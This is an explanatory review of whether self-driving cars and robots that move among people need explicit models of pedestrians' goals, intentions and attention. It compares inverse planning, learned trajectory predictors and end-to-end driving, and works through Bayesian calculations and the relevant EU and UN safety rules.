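# Does safe AI behaviour around people require explicit models of human intentions?

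## What it means to model an intention, and what counts as safe

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people have to allow for what those people will do next. Engineers disagree about how much a machine must infer about a person to do that safely. Some build in an estimate of what the person wants or has noticed. Others train a network on large amounts of driving data and let it learn what matters. Others limit the machine's speed and distance so that it can stop in time no matter what the person intends. Waymo's robotaxis have already driven well over 100 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

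An example shows what the disagreement is about. A woman is standing on the pavement, a step back from the kerb, as a car approaches at 50 km/h. A shop is across the road, and a bus stop is twenty metres along on her side. She may be about to cross, or she may equally have paused on her way to the bus.

A pedestrian's *goal* is the end state she is trying to reach, such as being on the far pavement or at the bus stop. Her *intention* is what she has decided to do, such as crossing here, whether or not she then does it. Her *attention* is what she is looking at or aware of, and the most important thing for predicting her behaviour around a car is whether she has noticed it. Her *action* is what she visibly does, such as stepping off the kerb. Her *trajectory* is her path, a sequence of positions, together with its timing. This definition of trajectory comes from *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*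 (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field.

The woman can want to reach the shop without having decided to cross here, since there may be a signalled crossing further up. She can also have decided to cross but still be standing there because the car is too close. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) uses much the same example of a pedestrian heading for a store, whose wish to cross stays constant while she looks for a crossing or a gap in the traffic. The paper treats intention as a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, and crossing as an observable event that may or may not follow. *PSI* (2021), a paper on how people interpret traffic scenes, uses the term "intention-behavior gap" for the fact that people do not, or cannot, always do what they intend.

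People can also move as if to cross the road without intending to. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Gautam and Saripalli, 2023) describes someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. A car that goes by movement alone might mistake this for the start of a crossing. The mistake may do no harm, because the car should brake for anyone in the road, whatever their reason for being there. Whether a pedestrian has noticed the car is harder to ignore. Of two people stepping off the kerb, one may have seen the car and be about to stop while the other is reading a phone, yet their trajectories can be identical for the first second.

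Researchers use the word "intention" inconsistently. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that "intention prediction" and "action prediction" appear about equally often in the literature and that, with few exceptions, both mean predicting the action. *Pedestrian Simulation* (2021), a review, separates desire, belief and intention, and notes that some traffic researchers use "intention" for the next thing a pedestrian wants to do, which is a desire under the review's definitions. A paper with "intention" in its title may therefore contain no estimate of anyone's state of mind.

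### From sensors to a chosen path

A conventional driving system decides how to respond to the woman in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce a list of objects, including a person, with their positions and speeds. A predictor then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often giving several possible futures and a probability for each. The planner compares paths for the car and picks one that makes progress without coming too close to where any object is likely to be. The system repeats these steps many times as the car approaches, so it can revise an early guess about the woman before reaching her.

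An intention variable could sit at any of these stages. In sensing, it could be a label attached to the detected person. Rudenko and colleagues list head orientation and awareness of the robot's presence among the cues that prediction methods use, and both bear on attention. In the predictor, the variable splits the future into cases:

P(path) = P(cross) × P(path | cross) + P(bus stop) × P(path | bus stop)

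If P(cross) is 0.3, the crossing case carries 30% of the probability and the bus-stop case carries the rest. A designer can also include attention by dividing the crossing case according to whether the pedestrian has seen the car. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) describes a model of this general kind by Kooij and colleagues, which takes account of a pedestrian's trajectory, distance to the kerb and awareness. The planner can also use P(cross) directly, without a predicted path, for instance by slowing the car whenever P(cross) passes some threshold.

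Companies have been merging these stages. In *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Kapania, an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, says that predicted trajectories originally went to a separate rule-based planner, but the networks that predict them now increasingly propose the car's own path too. Waymo's system uses one decoder both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. Its parts exchange learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning), but the system also keeps objects and road features in a structured form, and a separate layer on the car checks the network's paths. In a merged system, it is harder to identify where an estimate of the woman's intention would go, or to tell whether the network already contains one.

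### From an explicit model to none

An explicit intention model is a part of the system that has a named variable for a person's goal, intention or attention. Other parts of the system read this variable, and engineers can inspect it. An implicit model is information about what people will do that a trained network may hold in its internal activity without a named variable. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), describe a range of designs that makes this distinction precise.

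At the explicit end the robot has a "theory of mind", a set of assumptions about how another agent decides. In their version the person acts so as to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ(x_H, x_R, u_H, u_R)

Here x and u are the states and actions of the human H and the robot R. The function φ turns the situation into a list of features, such as closeness to the other car or progress along the road, and the weights θ express how much the person cares about each. The robot estimates θ from recorded behaviour. This is a form of inverse planning, which means inferring people's aims by working out which aims would make their actions sensible. The robot then predicts that the person will follow the plan that earns the most reward.

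In the "black-box" design, a neural network takes the recent history, the present state and the robot's own plan, and outputs a predicted plan for the person. Like the theory-of-mind robot, the black-box robot then chooses the plan that best serves its own objective given that prediction, but it has no explicit θ to inspect, only network weights. The "model-free" design also drops the prediction. Its network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and implicitly learns whatever it needs to know about people. End-to-end driving systems, in which one network trained as a whole turns sensor data into a path or controls, may also have no explicit variable for a person's aims.

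Even simpler systems have no model of the person. A safety envelope is a set of limits on speed and distance that keep a collision avoidable under stated assumptions. It can treat the woman as a body able to move at up to a certain speed. Constant-velocity prediction is nearly as simple, and assumes that she will keep her present speed and direction. Both rely on assumptions about how people move, but not about what this woman wants.

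A trained network's wiring diagram doesn't show whether it has an implicit model of intentions or none. An engineer would have to probe its internal activity or observe its behaviour in cases where people's intentions and movements differ. The word "intention" inside a system is also weak evidence that the system models intentions. *GRAVA* (2026) includes question-and-answer text for a driving model, with one question about a pedestrian's "current intention". The answer, that the pedestrian is walking slowly across the crosswalk or along the edge of the intersection, describes an action and a place. Such a sentence would function as an explicit variable if editing it changed the path the planner chose, but it would be closer to a caption if the network merely produced it alongside the path.

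Trajectory predictors, models that output the likely future positions of a person or vehicle, are the most awkward case. Suppose one assigns a 30% probability to a woman moving into the road and 70% to her continuing along the pavement. The 30% is an estimate of where she will be, not of whether she intends to cross, even though an engineer can inspect it and the planner can use it. It includes the chance that she steps out to look for the bus, and it doesn't show whether she has seen the car. A predictor that works from her movement also has little information while she stands still. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* warns that such an algorithm may flag people as no threat shortly before they cross.

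Some trajectory predictors, however, first estimate a likely destination and then a route to it, so they do contain a named variable for the goal. Both sides of the debate can therefore count trajectory prediction as an example of their approach. Evidence that better trajectory prediction prevents crashes would support the use of prediction in general, but it would favour explicit intention models only if the improvement came from the named variable.

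### Harm, progress and comfort

"Safe" is as hard to define as "intention". In the narrow sense, a machine is safe if it does no harm. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, treat this as a minimal requirement and list comfort, which they define as the absence of annoyance and stress, and politeness as separate principles. A car that passed the woman at full speed with half a metre to spare would touch nobody but fail badly on comfort and politeness. Francis and colleagues think that accommodating other people's goals and comfort requires understanding what they are perceiving, doing and trying to accomplish. This does not imply that a machine needs to understand all three to avoid hitting anyone.

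A car that stops for the woman and waits until she leaves also does no harm, but if she is meeting a friend there, it will wait a long time. In an extreme version of this, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops dead or makes needless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to machines that keep moving at the wrong pace, such as a car creeping across an intersection or a robot merging too quickly with people on foot. The creeping car is inefficient, and the robot that merges too quickly may be unsafe as well.

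Discomfort can also become a safety problem. Kapania gives the example of a car that wrongly predicts another vehicle will cut in and taps the brakes uncomfortably. That is a nuisance for a belted passenger, but someone standing in a driverless bus could fall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. It accordingly limits vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers to a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s², though it allows exceptions in an emergency.

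Regulators treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all harm. The Commission considers risk "unreasonable" when its overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 also require that there be no unreasonable risk, and that the driving match or exceed a competent human's. The regulation is not yet in force. The parties to the underlying treaty have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

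The Commission also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and other road users, without specifying how a manufacturer should achieve it. A car might meet this requirement by estimating the woman's intention, or it might do so by slowing down near every bus stop. The rules also cover efficiency. The EU regulation gives avoiding disruption to traffic flow as an example of how a car should adapt to conditions around it, and the draft UN text has a separate paragraph on unreasonable disruption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as joining from an on-ramp, do not breach that paragraph even when other drivers have to adjust their speed.

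### What "require" could mean

The strongest version of the claim that safe behaviour requires explicit models of intention is that safety is impossible without them. This is false if safety means only the absence of harm, since a car that stays parked hits nobody. A slow car is nearly as safe. Assuming half a second's delay and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 10 km/h stops in about two metres, whatever a pedestrian intends to do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes a similar approach to car parks. It limits cars that park themselves to 30 km/h and requires them to keep a safe distance from people and objects and to avoid all collisions with anyone crossing or cutting in ahead of them.

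At 50 km/h the same car needs about 21 metres to stop, and a woman one step from the road can be in it within a second. A more serious reading is that safety is impossible without an explicit model *at useful speeds*. A car that slowed to 10 km/h for everybody near a kerb would be almost pointless in a city, so a useful car must either distinguish the many people who will stay put from the few who will step out, or accept some risk. This is a good argument for some kind of prediction, but it does not yet show that the prediction must use a named variable for intention. Testing this means comparing machines that travel equally fast.

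A weaker claim is that an explicit model is the best engineering choice, or the easiest to check, even if safety doesn't require one. Swamy and colleagues give an engineering reason when they write that knowing how the world works might help a machine generalise beyond its experience. Checking matters after a near miss, when an engineer would like to look up what the car's system had inferred the woman was doing. Waymo says its structured representations allow validation of correctness and safety while the car drives, but the ones it names are objects, their attributes and road features. Engineers can inspect a system at that level even if it has no variable for anyone's intention.

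There are three positions on these questions. Advocates of inverse planning argue that a machine must infer people's goals, and perhaps what they are paying attention to, in order to predict behaviour it has not seen before. Advocates of learning from data argue that a network trained on enough driving will learn whatever about people matters for the task, so it does not need a separate model of intentions. Advocates of safety envelopes argue that machines should prevent harm by keeping within limits on speed and distance, under assumptions that do not depend on what anyone is thinking.

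## The case for inferring goals by inverse planning

Advocates of inverse planning observe that people usually walk somewhere for a reason. The woman at the kerb has taken only a step or two, and those steps could lead anywhere. But if she is heading for the shop across the road, most of what she does next follows from that goal. She will look for a gap in the traffic, step off the kerb and walk more or less straight over. A machine that inferred her goal from the first steps could forecast the later ones, even on a street where nobody has ever recorded a pedestrian. Inverse planning does this by taking a model of how people plan and running it backwards, from actions to goals.

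### From two steps to a goal

An engineer first lists the woman's possible goals, which here are crossing to the far pavement and going to the bus stop. Each goal needs a prior probability, which could come from counts of what people at this spot usually do. Suppose that 30% of them cross and 70% go to the bus stop.

The model then needs a value, Q, for each action under each goal. Q measures how good the action is for someone with that goal, including what she would still have to do afterwards. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple Q for a person walking through a room where a small drone is flying. It adds the length of her next step to the straight-line distance that would then remain to her goal, and Q is minus that total. Compared with a step straight towards the goal, a detour lowers Q by the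 extra distance it adds.

In the kerb example, the woman can step towards the kerb or along the pavement. Only differences in Q affect the result, so we can set the Q of the best action under each goal to 0. If she is going to the bus stop, a step towards the kerb has a Q of -1, about what the distance formula gives for a one-metre step sideways when the goal is twenty metres away. If she is crossing, a step along the pavement has a Q of -2, because she may also miss her gap in the traffic.

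A perfectly efficient person would always take the action with the highest Q. Real people dawdle and drift, and the Boltzmann rule allows for this by making better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a, goal))

The sum runs over every action a she could take. The rationality coefficient β determines how strongly her choices follow Q. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. With β = 1, someone who is crossing steps towards the kerb with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-2)), or 0.88.

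| Goal | Prior | Q of a step towards the kerb | Q of a step along the pavement | Chance of a step towards the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.3 | 0 | -2 | 0.88 |
| Bus stop | 0.7 | -1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Now the woman takes one step towards the kerb. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The product is 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.264 for crossing and 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.189 for the bus stop. Dividing each product by their sum gives crossing a probability of about 0.58. A second step towards the kerb raises it to about 0.82. If her first step had been along the pavement, the probability of crossing would have dropped to about 0.07.

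Each step towards the kerb multiplies the odds of crossing by about 3.3, whatever the prior. After only two steps, the prior still matters a good deal. On a stretch of road where only 5% of people cross, the same two steps would bring the probability of crossing to about 0.36. The example also keeps Q fixed, whereas a working system would recompute it as the woman moved and the traffic changed.

The last stage turns the goal probabilities into a forecast, using the same split into cases as before:

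P(next action | actions so far) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions so far)

After one step, the chance that her next step is also towards the kerb is 0.58 × 0.88 + 0.42 × 0.27, or about 0.63. After two steps it is about 0.77. Fisac and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation moment by moment. From each place where the person might be, they spread the probability over the places she could reach next, which produces a map of where she may be at each future time. Their drone then looks for an efficient path on which the chance of a collision stays below a threshold, set at 1% in their demonstration. The car in the kerb scene would do the same with a map of the road and the pavement, which would always give some probability to her heading for the bus stop.

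### Do people infer goals this way?

The method borrows from a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested that theory by comparing its predictions with human judgements. They showed volunteers a small circle, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall in the way. When the animation paused, the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

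Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a stop at an intermediate point, or subgoal. The fourth used a rule of thumb that the alien was probably heading for whatever it had just moved towards. In the first experiment, 16 people judged 99 animations as they unfolded. In the second, another 16 saw each path up to its last pause and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and then judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the volunteers' average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

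| Model | Goal during the walk | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | -0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heading rule did almost as well as the best inverse-planning model. Most paths pointed clearly at one goal, so remembering the earlier steps usually added little. The difference came from a few trials in which the wall had a gap. If the alien walked round the wall instead of going through the gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when its latest moves fitted both equally well. The heading rule rated the two about equal. People apparently reasoned that an alien bound for B would have taken the short cut.

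Similar evidence is available on a street. If the woman has just walked past a signalled crossing, she is less likely to want to reach the far pavement than her position at the kerb would suggest. A car that used only her current direction would miss this. Experiments with mazes cannot measure how often such cases arise in traffic or whether they matter for safety.

The third experiment bears more directly on prediction. When an alien had repeatedly made a detour through the same square, people expected it to pass through that square from a new start too, and the predictions of the model with subgoals closely matched theirs. The model with a single fixed goal always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal and predicted more changes.

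These results are good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, but much weaker evidence that a machine doing the same would infer people's goals correctly. Baker and colleagues designed the paths themselves, so the answers could be checked only against other observers' opinions, not against a walker's real goal. In the first two experiments, they also marked the possible goals on the screen. A car has no such list and must allow for destinations its designers never thought of.

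### From mazes to pedestrians

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the idea to real pedestrians. They assumed that people act efficiently to reach their destinations, but their program learned what counts as efficient from recorded walks instead of having it specified by hand. It learned a cost for each feature of the surroundings. For instance, if people keep away from walls even when this makes their route longer, the floor beside a wall gets a higher cost.

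Many different costs could explain the same walks, and Ziebart and colleagues chose among the possible models by the principle of maximum entropy. This means picking the model that reproduces the recorded behaviour on average and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. In a model of this kind a path becomes exponentially less likely as its total cost rises, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths. When someone has walked from A to B, inferring the destination then takes a short formula:

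P(destination | walk from A to B) ∝ P(destination) × exp(C(A) - C(B))

C(A) is the cost of reaching that destination from A, and C(B) is the cost from B. Each combines the possible routes, giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost. A destination becomes more probable if the walk has lowered the cost of reaching it. If walking ten metres cuts the cost of reaching the shop by 8 and the cost of reaching the bus stop by 5, the odds of the shop over the bus stop rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

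The data for this pedestrian work came from indoors, and Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis describes an evaluation on weeks of recorded movement. In the 2009 paper, the team passed the forecasts to a robot's planner, which had to balance reaching the robot's goal quickly against staying out of people's way. They reported that the forecasts improved this balance. The result supports the claim that inferred destinations help a robot keep out of people's way indoors, without traffic. It leaves open whether they would prevent a collision at 50 km/h.

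The same approach works for drivers, whose goals are much farther away. In 2008 Ziebart and three colleagues trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. They used it to infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination from only part of the route.

Later researchers applied the method to pedestrians. Rehder and Kloeden's *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction* treats a pedestrian's destination as a hidden variable, which turns prediction into a planning problem. *Intent-Aware Long-Term Prediction of Pedestrian Motion*, by Karasev, Ayvaci and colleagues, also infers a hidden goal, and includes traffic lights among the constraints on how people pursue it. Someone who stops at a red light still wants to cross, so a model that keeps track of her goal can predict that she will set off when the signal changes. A forecast based on her speed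 alone would predict that she remains there indefinitely.

### What she knows about the car

So far the woman has been assumed to know everything relevant about her surroundings. Baker and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments and described it as a special case. They also sketch a fuller scheme in which a person's actions depend on her goal and her beliefs, and her beliefs depend on what she has been able to see. The observer must then infer her beliefs as well as her goal.

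The model treats whether she has noticed the car as another hidden variable, either seen or not seen, and calculates Q separately for each value. Suppose she has reached the kerb and certainly wants to cross, and the car is too close to stop comfortably. Waiting has a Q of -1 in both cases, since it only delays her. Stepping out has a Q of 0 if she has not seen the car and -5 if she has. With β = 1, she steps out with a probability of 0.73 if she has not seen the car and 0.02 if she has.

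If 80% of people in her position have noticed the car, the overall chance that she steps out is about 0.16. More than nine-tenths of that chance comes from the 20% who haven't noticed it. Clearly seeing her look at the car would therefore lower the estimate greatly, while learning more about her destination would hardly change it, because the model already assigns probability 1 to her wanting to cross.

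Her behaviour also gives some evidence of what she has seen. If she waits briefly when she could have stepped out, the probability that she has noticed the car rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. But this inference works only because the example treats her goal as known. A woman standing still at the kerb may have seen the car and be waiting for it to pass, or she may not want to cross and not know the car is there. A model that infers goals and beliefs together has to divide the probability between such explanations, and will often need other evidence, such as the direction of her head, to choose between them.

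Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how well a model could infer people's beliefs from their movements. They had 102 online participants steer a figure across a grid and past a simulated robot. They told each participant whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed spot, or chase them. Because the researchers knew what each participant believed about the robot, they could check whether the model inferred it correctly from the moves alone.

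The model correctly identified a person's belief about the robot 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was wrong, it mostly confused beliefs that called for similar caution. It mixed up the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed spot, both of which people could safely pass at close range, and the randomly moving robot with the chasing one. Knowing only that a person thinks the robot is safe to pass might be enough to avoid a collision.

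Brooks and Szafir also expected that inferring beliefs would improve the inference of goals, but they found no clear benefit. A simpler model, in which people treated the robot as a fixed obstacle, did slightly better early in each walk and slightly worse later. Beliefs are easy to add to the mathematics, but here they were hard to estimate from movement and did little to improve estimates of where people were going.

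### Planning around a person's reaction

If a self-driving car forecasts what people will do and then plans a path around them, its forecast leaves out how they will react to the path it chooses. In traffic, people often do react. Drivers let others in, and pedestrians wait for a car that is clearly not slowing down. A car that doesn't account for these reactions may wait at the end of a slip road until there is a gap it can enter without anyone making room.

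Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes the reaction into account. They first used recorded driving to learn a reward function for human drivers. The planner then works in two layers. For each plan u_R that the car might follow, it calculates the plan u_H that would serve the human driver best:

u_H\*(u_R) = the plan u_H that maximises R_H(u_H, u_R)

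It then chooses the car's own plan with that response built in:

u_R\* = the plan u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

R_H and R_R are the total rewards of the human and the robot over the next few moments. Nobody programmed particular manoeuvres into the car, but the planner produced some recognisable ones. The car merged in front of a human driver because the planner predicted that the driver would slow down. At a junction, when the researchers rewarded it for letting the human go first, the car edged backwards. People in a driving simulator responded broadly as the planner had predicted.

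A forecast learned from recordings could also take the car's plan as an input, as the "black-box" design of Swamy and colleagues does. The argument for a reward function is that it predicts a response to any plan, including one that no recorded car has tried. For example, few recordings will show how drivers respond to a car that reverses slightly at a junction, but a driver who wants to make progress and avoid a collision has an obvious reason to go ahead.

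To avoid an endless regress in which each party reasons about the other's reasoning, these planners assume that the modelled human knows the car's plan in advance. Swamy and colleagues, who make the same assumption, call it "very strong" and compare it to mind-reading. It fails badly for the woman who has not seen the car. A planner that held the car's speed on the prediction that she would wait would be relying on a reaction she had no reason to make. Any car that relies on people's reactions therefore needs either some estimate of their attention or a path that remains safe if they don't react.

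Fisac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the person does not react to the robot, so the robot must keep a safe distance on its own. If she does move out of the way, that only helps. This is the more cautious choice, and it suits a small drone in a large room, but a car joining a busy motorway on that assumption might wait a long time. A designer can infer people's goals without relying on their reactions, and the safety argument for inferring goals is much stronger than the one for relying on reactions.

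### Why a goal might be worth naming

Advocates most often mention that the method needs little data. A system that learns directly how people move needs examples from every kind of situation. Baker and colleagues contrast this with modelling the general principles behind purposeful action, which can predict behaviour in new situations without many earlier observations. For example, a model that specifies a few things people avoid and a list of possible destinations may work on many different streets.

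Ziebart and colleagues' main argument for their approach is that what it learns carries over to new settings. The learned costs belong to features of the surroundings rather than to particular places, so they still apply when someone rearranges the furniture, or in a different building. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a similar project's predictions adapt to new environments with little or no extra training data and beat typical linear models. Linear models that only extend a person's current motion are easy to beat, though, and a network trained on millions of street scenes would be a harder test. In the driving simulation by Swamy and colleagues, the robot with a theory of mind did learn from less data than the black-box versions, but the simulated human fitted its assumptions exactly.

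The more interesting claim is that knowing a person's goal lets a machine predict responses that are missing from its data. If a lorry parks across the pavement between the woman and the bus stop, her goal stays the same, but her easiest route now runs through the road. A model that recalculates the effort each route takes will predict this at once, even if nobody has ever walked round a lorry there. It will also predict that she returns to the pavement afterwards, which a model that had only labelled her as "crossing" would get wrong. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already used inferred goals this way to predict what a simulated figure would do when its surroundings changed.

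A network might make the same forecast if it were trained on enough examples of people walking round obstacles. The case for modelling goals explicitly is therefore strongest in rare situations, where examples are scarce and a wrong forecast may be harmful. These are also the situations where the goal model is hardest to check.

Engineers can also inspect the result. After a near miss, they could look up that the car had given crossing a probability of 0.58 when it began to brake, and trace that number to a prior of 0.3 and one step towards the kerb. They could then rerun the calculation with a different prior to see whether the car would have braked sooner. However, these numbers are only the model's estimate of what she intended. If she was stepping forward to read a timetable at the kerb, and nobody had included that in the list of goals, the model would have divided the probability between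 two wrong goals.

### Can behaviour reveal both goals and rationality?

Inverse planning explains behaviour by a goal and a way of choosing actions, neither of which is observed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite number of goals could explain any observed behaviour. Suppose an engineer adds "stepping out to look for the bus" to the list of goals for the kerb scene, with the same Q values as crossing. If crossing has a prior of 0.2 and looking for the bus has a prior of 0.1, crossing stays exactly twice as likely however many steps the woman takes towards the kerb. After two steps, the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.27. The ambiguity does little harm at that point, since the car should slow down for either goal.

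Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, raise a deeper problem when the observer does not know how rational the person is. With β = 1, a woman who wants to reach the far pavement steps towards the kerb with probability 0.88. If we reverse the sign of every Q, so that she wants to stay away from the far pavement, and set β to -1, so that she tends to choose whatever is worse for her, the probability is still 0.88. The two descriptions give her opposite desires but predict the same behaviour, so further observation can never distinguish them. A third description, in which she wants nothing and moves this way out of habit, fits just as well.

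Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, formally the one with the shortest description, is not enough to pick out the sensible one, because some of the perverse explanations are about as short. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply those assumptions.

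This result is serious for a machine that is supposed to find out what people want and then provide it. If it settled on the reversed description, it would work against them. A car at a kerb, however, only has to predict where the woman will go. Two descriptions that agree about her behaviour in every situation give the same forecasts, so the car does not need to choose between them.

The car has trouble when different explanations fit what it has seen but predict different things next. In the maze experiments, for example, a detour might be a random wobble by someone with a simple goal, or a deliberate visit to a subgoal. Both explanations fit the recorded path, but they give different forecasts from a new starting point. The estimate of β also depends on which explanation a model allows. When Baker and colleagues fitted their models to the volunteers' answers from the first experiment,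 the model with a single fixed goal did best with β at 0.5, because it could explain detours only as noise. The models that allowed changes of goal or subgoals did best at 2.0 and 2.5 on the same answers. So β partly measures how good the engineer's list of goals is, and isn't simply a fact about people. Fisac and colleagues likewise treat β as confidence in the model, and have the robot re-estimate it as it watches, because a β that is too high makes a forecast overconfident.

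The objection thus applies to the advantage that advocates claim, forecasting in situations that nobody has recorded. They reply that ordinary assumptions about ordinary goals are enough. People near roads are mostly trying to get somewhere, prefer shorter routes, and want to avoid being hit by a car. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the inference needs strong prior knowledge, and they point to experiments in which infants of six to twelve months already expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. People evidently predict one another with assumptions of this sort, without first solving the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

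The reply is convincing for most walking, partly because engineers can test it. They can't observe a pedestrian's true goal, but they can check whether forecasts based on an assumed goal match where she went. Recorded walks, however, are mainly of people for whom the assumptions hold, with few drunk people or children running after a ball. An engineer can add the ball to the list of goals, and can give the child a lower β or a smaller penalty for stepping in front of a car, but someone has to think of this before the child appears.

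## The case for learning from data and leaving intentions implicit

Advocates of learning from data prefer to handle cases like the child chasing a ball by training on recordings. If cameras on a fleet of cars have filmed enough children running into the road, a network can learn what such a child tends to do next without anyone choosing a goal or a β for her. These advocates can accept that people act on goals and still deny that an engineer must write those goals down.

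### How a learned predictor works

A learned trajectory predictor works from the recent movements of road users. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) examined three such networks, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. For each road user, the input is a series of snapshots giving position, heading, speed and acceleration. In Waymo's public driving data, 11 snapshots cover 1.1 seconds. The networks also receive a map, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of up to 48 other road users. They receive no camera images and no direct information about where the woman at the kerb is looking, so anything they learn about her attention has to come from how she moves.

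The next part of the network, the encoder, turns each piece of input into a list of 128 numbers. Its layers then update each list with information from the others, using learned weights to control how much each one contributes. The woman's list might take in information about a crossing five metres away and a car that is slowing down, but nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers.

The network uses the encoded scene to produce six possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence. It needs several because a single forecast would often fall between the real possibilities. Suppose that in five seconds the woman will be either at the kerb or on the far side of a seven-metre road, and that 30% of people in her position cross. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error puts her 2.1 metres into the road, where she will not be in either case. Two paths represent the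 situation much better, one crossing with a confidence of 0.3 and one staying at the kerb with a confidence of 0.7.

To train the network, engineers compare its paths with what the person in the recording did. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which commonly takes this form:

loss = -log p(recorded path | closest predicted path) - log(confidence in that path)

The term with p is small when the closest of the six paths runs near the recorded one. The confidence term is small when the network gave that path high confidence. If it gave crossing a confidence of 0.3 and the woman crosses, the confidence term is 1.20, and if she stays it is 0.36. Over thousands of similar scenes in which 30% of people cross, the average is lowest when the confidence is exactly 0.3. Training on this loss therefore pushes the network towards calibration, where its stated probabilities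 match how often things happen, even though nobody has recorded what any pedestrian wanted.

Two of the six paths can lead to the same doorway at different speeds, so the paths do not necessarily represent six different goals. The fourth path on the list may be a crossing in one scene and a U-turn in the next.

Such a predictor has the practical advantage of improving with more data. Kapania reports that Motional made its training dataset 40 times larger and improved its measures of on-road comfort by nearly 50%. The company also made the network five times larger, and early results pointed to a further gain of 30 to 50%. These figures are the company's own and measure comfort rather than collisions. Larger networks also brought a higher risk of unrealistic forecasts, such as predicting that a car slowing for a stop sign would parallel park. Motional hopes to give its models more visual information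 so that they can respond to things like a pedestrian looking at a phone. This would provide evidence of attention without requiring an explicit variable for it.

### Removing the interface between prediction and planning

In a conventional system, the planner receives the six paths and their confidences and nothing else about the woman. If she is holding a toddler's hand, that affects the plan only to the extent that it changed the paths. An engineer who thinks this matters has to add a field for it, label examples and rewrite the planner to use it.

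End-to-end driving removes this hand-made interface. Training can then optimise perception and planning jointly, which *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies as the benefit. When the final path is wrong, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight in the network would have altered the error. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that these gradients, which are used to correct the weights, flow from the output back to the part of the network that processes the raw input. If a car passes too close to people with toddlers, training can strengthen whatever visual features distinguish such people, even if no engineer has noticed the pattern.

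A small research network shows that a planner needs little of the conventional structure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner whose inputs are an image from one front camera, the car's own motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, estimates how far each one is from the path the recorded car took, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. During training, the five proposals closest to the recorded path are used to correct the path generator. The network outputs no forecast of what other road users will do, and a pedestrian can affect its choice of path only through the camera image.

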